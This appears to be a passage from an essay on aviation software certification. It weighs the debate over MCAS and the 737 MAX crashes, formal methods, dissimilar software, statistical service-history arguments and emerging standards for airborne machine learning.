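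Daniels' symposium paper listed lack of FAA oversight as "Fallacy #1". Ladkin objected that the House committee had put it first among six major failings. Daniels replied that he had been answering newspaper articles that blamed the crashes on the FAA's delegating certification work to Boeing. He wrote that European regulators have a similar arrangement, and that once everyone had agreed on Level C, the FAA would have paid little attention to MCAS under the old system either. Hampton and Daniels add that the FAA would not have joined software audits at that level for an established supplier such as Rockwell Collins, which developed MCAS. But Daniels agreed that the FAA deserved criticism for accepting Level C, and called Boeing's reasons for the lower rating "very poor".

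This clarification removes much of the disagreement, but it doesn't fully clear the delegation system. The House committee found that the FAA at first kept approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing as well in December 2016. FAA engineers could have challenged the rating in that analysis, though they would also have needed information that Boeing had not given them. An international review team believed that if FAA staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a formal paper on MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overcome the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. A later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found fault with both certification and delegation. According to The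 Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, one of its main findings was that the certification process is inadequate for new systems added to old aircraft models.

More broadly, Appicharla objects that Daniels leaves out human and organisational factors. He borrows the psychologist James Reason's term "latent failures" for poor decisions by an organisation's leaders that do no harm until something else goes wrong. His examples include production pressure at Boeing, its presentation of MCAS as just an extension of an older trim system, and the lack of a board safety committee until April 2019. He also accuses Daniels of suggesting that better airmanship could have saved the Ethiopian flight while overlooking the failure in how MCAS interacted with the pilots. He thinks better requirements may be necessary but are not sufficient.

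The criticism fits the 2022 paper, which covers the crashes in one sentence, though Appicharla acknowledges that its subject was software reliability. It is less fair to Daniels' work as a whole. In a 2021 article, he and Hampton describe how Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and how having to provide simulator training could have cost the company $400 million with one airline alone. They attribute the disaster to failures in processes and practices, "a very human problem" that software cannot fix. The internal emails strengthen Appicharla's main point, because Boeing had engineers who asked the right questions, and better methods of writing requirements would not have made their colleagues take those questions seriously.

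### Better requirements and formal methods

Daniels recommends getting better at writing and validating requirements. The repair of MCAS shows how much this could have achieved. An earlier version of the system, which Boeing fitted to the KC-46 military tanker, already had several of the protections that the airliner lacked.

| | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the repair | KC-46 tanker |
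|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Two; MCAS is disabled if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | At least two |
| Stabiliser movements | Repeated | One for each high-angle event | One for each activation |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Low enough to counter with the control column alone | Limited |

All three changes to the 737 MAX in the table are changes to requirements. But regulators also insisted on revised manuals, simulator training and a standard alert for sensor disagreement, which supports Appicharla's view that requirements were only part of the problem. Ladkin agreed with Daniels' remedy but thought it had to involve more than software specialists. Aerospace engineers had written the faulty system requirements and then missed the errors in ground and flight tests, so most of the work would fall outside DO-178C.

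Daniels and Tudor want engineers to use formal methods, writing requirements in a language with an exact mathematical meaning and using tools to check that the requirements are complete and consistent. Testing and simulation would add confidence where needed. As evidence that formal methods have practical value, they cite a Microsoft tool that has greatly reduced Windows crashes, though it checks the code of device drivers rather than requirements.

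The 2018 Warwick trial supports them mainly on speed. All three methods found the 48 planted errors, but the formal-methods tool, which Tudor's company makes, cut one task from 52 hours to 10. A firm called York Metrics designed the measurements, and three people at a second company repeated one of the tasks and got similar results. Whoever planted the errors already knew they were errors, so the trial can't show whether any of these methods would catch a wrong requirement that the whole project believes is right.

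The software engineer Michael Jackson raised this difficulty in the 2020 discussion. He wrote that formal methods prevent mistakes in reasoning about a model, but that the relationship between the model and the real world may be "a more prolific source" of failure. The Warsaw requirement was consistent but wrong about the world, because an aircraft can be on the runway without weight on both struts. Daniels and Tudor accept that formal techniques depend on assumptions about the environment.

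MCAS shows both the limit and the possible benefit of formal modelling. An engineer might try to prove that the trim rule never interferes with recovery from a dive. If the model treats the sensor reading as the true angle of attack, each activation lowers the reading, and the proof may well succeed. If the model allows the reading to stay high, a tool can find the dangerous sequence within a few steps. The engineer has to think of including the failed sensor, because a consistency check won't reveal that it is missing. People at Boeing had already thought of it, and a formal model would have let them test their colleague's assurance that MCAS would shut down immediately.

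## Statistical testing, service history and machine learning

Engineers can also gather evidence about software by running it for a long time and counting the failures, without examining its requirements. Daniels and Tudor wrote their 2022 paper mainly to warn against trusting such counts. Companies were lobbying to use software not developed to any standard, provided it had a long enough product service history. This is a record of past operation offered as evidence that the software is fit for a safety-critical use. In 2021 RTCA and EUROCAE directed a joint committee (SC-240 at RTCA, WG-117 at EUROCAE) to write guidance on using commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history in airborne systems.

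### Dissimilar software

Daniels and Tudor also objected to EASA's interest in dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes, so that a vote between channels can catch a software defect as well as a broken sensor. At a meeting that one of them attended, EASA said it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a common failure that removes all flight control. EASA has stressed that it requires independence but does not mandate dissimilar software. Daniels and Tudor traced its position to a 2014 draft that EASA never formally issued, and from there to a paper that the certification authorities have since withdrawn.

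In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same requirements fail independently. Each program was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. If three programs each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, a majority vote would fail about three times in a million, an improvement of more than 300-fold. But when Les Hatton reanalysed Knight and Leveson's data in 1997, he estimated an improvement of five to nine times.

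Daniels and Tudor want more research before anyone relies on dissimilar programs for ultra-high reliability, and one experiment from the 1980s is weak evidence for a rule. But even a fivefold improvement would support EASA's narrower view, expressed at the meeting, that a single well-made version is not enough for flight controls. Dissimilar programs do not protect against a mistake in the requirements, because every team works from the same requirements.

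### What a clean record can show

The statistical case for service history usually starts from the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials, each with the same probability of failure, *p*. Tossing a coin is the standard example. If each run of a program is a trial, the probability that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A larger *p* makes a clean record less likely. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the analyst sets that probability to 5%:

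(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true probability of failure were higher than this, a failure-free record of this length would occur less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

For software that runs continuously, failures can be modelled as a Poisson process, arriving at a constant average rate per hour. The probability of no failures in *t* hours falls exponentially with *t*, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is again 3/*t*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion per hour therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One computer would need about 340,000 years to run that long. The world's large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that pace, they would together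 need 38 years, and every aircraft would have to carry the same version of the software throughout.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a table of these figures for existing software. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Some functions, such as an emergency shutdown, act only on demand, while others run continuously.

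| Level | Failure-free demands needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

Littlewood (2015) argued in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that software can have a probability of failure even though it is deterministic. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly, but nobody knows when they will recur. Probability is the way to reason about this uncertainty in the inputs. He had been giving this answer for 30 years to the common objection that a probability of failure makes no sense for deterministic software.

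He readily conceded that probably nobody could show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before certification. From Boeing's accident statistics, he inferred that critical computers such as those in the A320 had demonstrated something like 10⁻⁸ per hour, but only after hundreds of millions of hours in service. A new aircraft has to be at least as good on the day it enters service, when it has almost no service history. DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models because the committee lacked confidence in their results. Littlewood was "a little uncomfortable" because he suspected this could mean the industry was able to measure reliability but chose not to, knowing the result would fall far short of the target.

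### The counter and the leap day

Daniels and Tudor accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they dispute that the probability of failure stays the same from run to run. They offer two main counterexamples.

Suppose a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. After the counter reaches its maximum of 65,535, the next run wraps it around to zero and the program produces a wrong output. An observer who had watched 65,535 successful runs would calculate a 95% bound of 3/65,535, or about one failure in 22,000 runs, even though the next run is certain to fail.

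The bound is correct as a long-run average. If the program recovers after each wrap-around, it fails once in every 65,536 runs, below the bound of one in 22,000. But the failures do not occur at random, so the average is of little use to anyone who depends on run 65,536.

In the other example, a program mishandles 29 February. Someone starts it on 1 March 2016, and by the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing. Daniels and Tudor write that the observer would now have "a high degree of confidence" that the software is correct, but it fails the next day.

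The paper does not calculate how much confidence its example of 35,040 failure-free hours justifies. Ladkin complained on the mailing list (2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*) that the paper ignored confidence and its assessment, and added that Daniels already knew how statisticians would answer most of the examples. The complaint is slightly too strong, since the paper reprints the IEC table, but the calculation does weaken the example. With 95% confidence, 35,040 hours without a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/35,040 per hour, which is about 9 failures in 100,000 hours, or one every 16 months. This does not justify high confidence that a program is correct. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take more than 85,000 times as many failure-free hours.

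More hours of operation would not have helped, however. A million copies of the program, all started on 1 March 2016, would have accumulated 35 billion hours without failure, giving a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and then all failed on the same day. The bound applies only to the conditions in the record, which would contain no leap day however many copies ran. Daniels and Tudor similarly argue that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours.

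They add some practical limits that apply even where the model fits. If the software fails during the trial and is repaired, the count of hours goes back to zero. Running for 10,000 hours without a failure is good evidence about the next 10,000 hours, but running for 10,000 hours with ten failures is not, even if all ten have since been repaired and the program has no known defects. The count also restarts with each new version, unless the developer can justify carrying the old hours over. In the A320 recall of 2025, for example, hours flown with earlier versions of the software were no guide to how L104 would behave.

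### Ladkin's reply

Later in 2022, Ladkin answered in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that neither example consists of Bernoulli trials, so neither can show that the Bernoulli model is flawed. The analyst has to define a trial before counting any. Each trial needs a known starting state, an input that starts the software, and an output that is clearly a success or a failure. The analyst then has to argue that each trial is independent of earlier ones.

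Ladkin illustrates this with a simplified device for shutting down a nuclear reactor. An input line goes high when the reactor is in an abnormal state, and if it stays high for a set time, the device must issue the shutdown command. Afterwards, all its memory returns to zero, so nothing can carry over from one trial to the next, and a constant probability of failure is plausible. Daniels and Tudor's program keeps the value of its counter, which breaks the independence the model requires. Developers of critical software know this problem well and usually clear the memory before each calculation.

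In the leap-day example, the date is an input to the program. Every date in the record comes before any date on which someone would rely on the result, so the observed and future conditions do not overlap. Ladkin would expect an engineer to try to separate the date-dependent part of the software and analyse its code, and to use statistics only on the rest. He also points out that a Bernoulli process counts trials, not elapsed time, so an argument about hours needs a different model, such as a Poisson process.

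Ladkin is right about the mathematics. A case that breaks a model's assumptions can't refute the model, and the examples don't justify the conclusion that Bernoulli models are "fundamentally flawed". Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the model might suit a safety interlock with no memory, which is close to Ladkin's own example. The remaining disagreement is about how often engineers can know in practice that the assumptions hold.

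One of Ladkin's own examples supports doubts about service history. Experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on it for timing. Anyone compiling a service history for that radar would have left GPS reception off the list of operating conditions, because nobody knew the radar depended on it. Ladkin answers that developers of critical systems must know exactly what their inputs are and generally shouldn't build on library code that nobody has analysed. That is sound advice, but the commercial and open-source products for which companies want to claim service history are full of such code.

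Ladkin seems to agree about the worst cases. In another message in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, Ladkin (2022) described a typical "horror story" in which a company collects ten years of data from its Linux customers, puts the data through a published formula and advertises the result as showing fitness for SIL 4. He wrote that software as complex as Linux tends to be far from meeting the formula's conditions.

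Ladkin's main complaint about abandoning statistics is what he calls Michael's Problem, after a colleague whose company makes sensors for industrial processes. The sensors' software has not caused a failure in decades, but it predates the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The company would then be replacing software that has an excellent record with software that has hardly any record. Ladkin thinks it would be more sensible to keep the old software, and Daniels and Tudor offer no way to justify that. Michael would need to show that the new application makes the same demands on the sensors as the old ones did. In Daniels and Tudor's example of the Ariane 5 rocket, a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

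### Modest targets and thirty years of service

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, were more worried about systems with modest targets. They cite the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose software-based primary protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The target could be that modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 failure-free demands support this target at 95% confidence, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the system met it. The Bernoulli assumptions are also plausible for a reactor protection system, because a year may pass between demands and the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next.

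They agree that failing to sample the dates on which software will run is a textbook mistake. But Daniels and Tudor cite no case of anyone making it, and misuse would not be a reason to give up the method. Memory is not an insurmountable problem either, because Littlewood and Strigini had explained in a 1997 report for the European Space Agency how to test software that retains state.

Daniels and Tudor reject statistical arguments from past operation, yet they rest their own case for DO-178B and DO-178C on nearly 30 years of service. Littlewood and Strigini's most telling criticism is that this is itself a statistical argument, made in a "rather hand-waving manner". To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because their developers followed the guidance. They could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft type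 will also meet the target.

That estimate might be weak, judging by a rough calculation. Suppose 30 new aircraft types had entered service with DO-178B software and none had ever suffered a catastrophic software failure. If each type is one trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next type will suffer one is about 10%. The number 30 is only an example, but there have never been enough airliner types to bring the bound down to a reassuring level. Littlewood and Strigini think a real estimate would almost certainly leave too high a probability of catastrophe over a type's lifetime. They would reduce that probability by adding evidence from tests and operation.

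Daniels and Tudor's claim to offer evidence of safety before a system enters service is easier to defend if it refers to formal methods. A proof that a program meets its specification covers the run on which the counter reads 65,535, which a tester sampling runs could easily miss. Ladkin's advice to analyse the date-dependent code separately rests on the same idea. But a proof doesn't provide a failure rate for the system.

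Much of the apparent dispute is therefore about emphasis. Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service, that the industry's record is extraordinarily good, and that engineers can't simply apply a number from the IEC table. Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, went further and wrote that statistical evaluation can't positively establish the reliability required at SIL 2 to SIL 4, though it can show in hindsight whether a system achieved it. His claim fits systems that run continuously, where SIL 2 needs 30 million failure-free hours, better than systems that act on demand, where it needs only 3,000 failure-free demands. An airliner's flight controls run continuously and have far stricter targets, so Daniels's scepticism is justified for the systems he works on, though it is too broad as a general rule for software.

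Neither Daniels nor Tudor appears to have published a reply. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC*, which runs to October 2025, contains none, but it also omits their original paper, so a reply could be missing too.

### Machine learning

Machine learning makes this dispute harder to avoid. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace its millions of numerical weights to written requirements. Structural coverage also becomes uninformative, because a single test can exercise every neuron. Much of the remaining evidence is statistical, such as the expected error on data the network has not seen. Pai (2023) reported in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the committee writing the new standard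 was already split over whether a trained model has a failure rate, as engineers are over ordinary software.

Daniels seems to have published no position on machine learning. He co-authored *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which considered whether autonomous functions would have changed the outcome of past accidents. In *Looking Beyond the Horizon*, Daniels and Parsons (2025) drew lessons from the Post Office Horizon scandal about harm from systems that nobody had regarded as safety-related. Neither abstract mentions machine learning. The following points are inferred from his other work. His objection about the counter would not apply to a network that stops learning before it enters service and keeps no memory between inputs. His leap-day objection would still apply, because test data can omit conditions that the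 aircraft later meets.

Regulators have started with less critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude Levels A and B, and that the FAA has agreed a means of compliance for a Level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements. The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will at first cover only Levels C and D. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished product.
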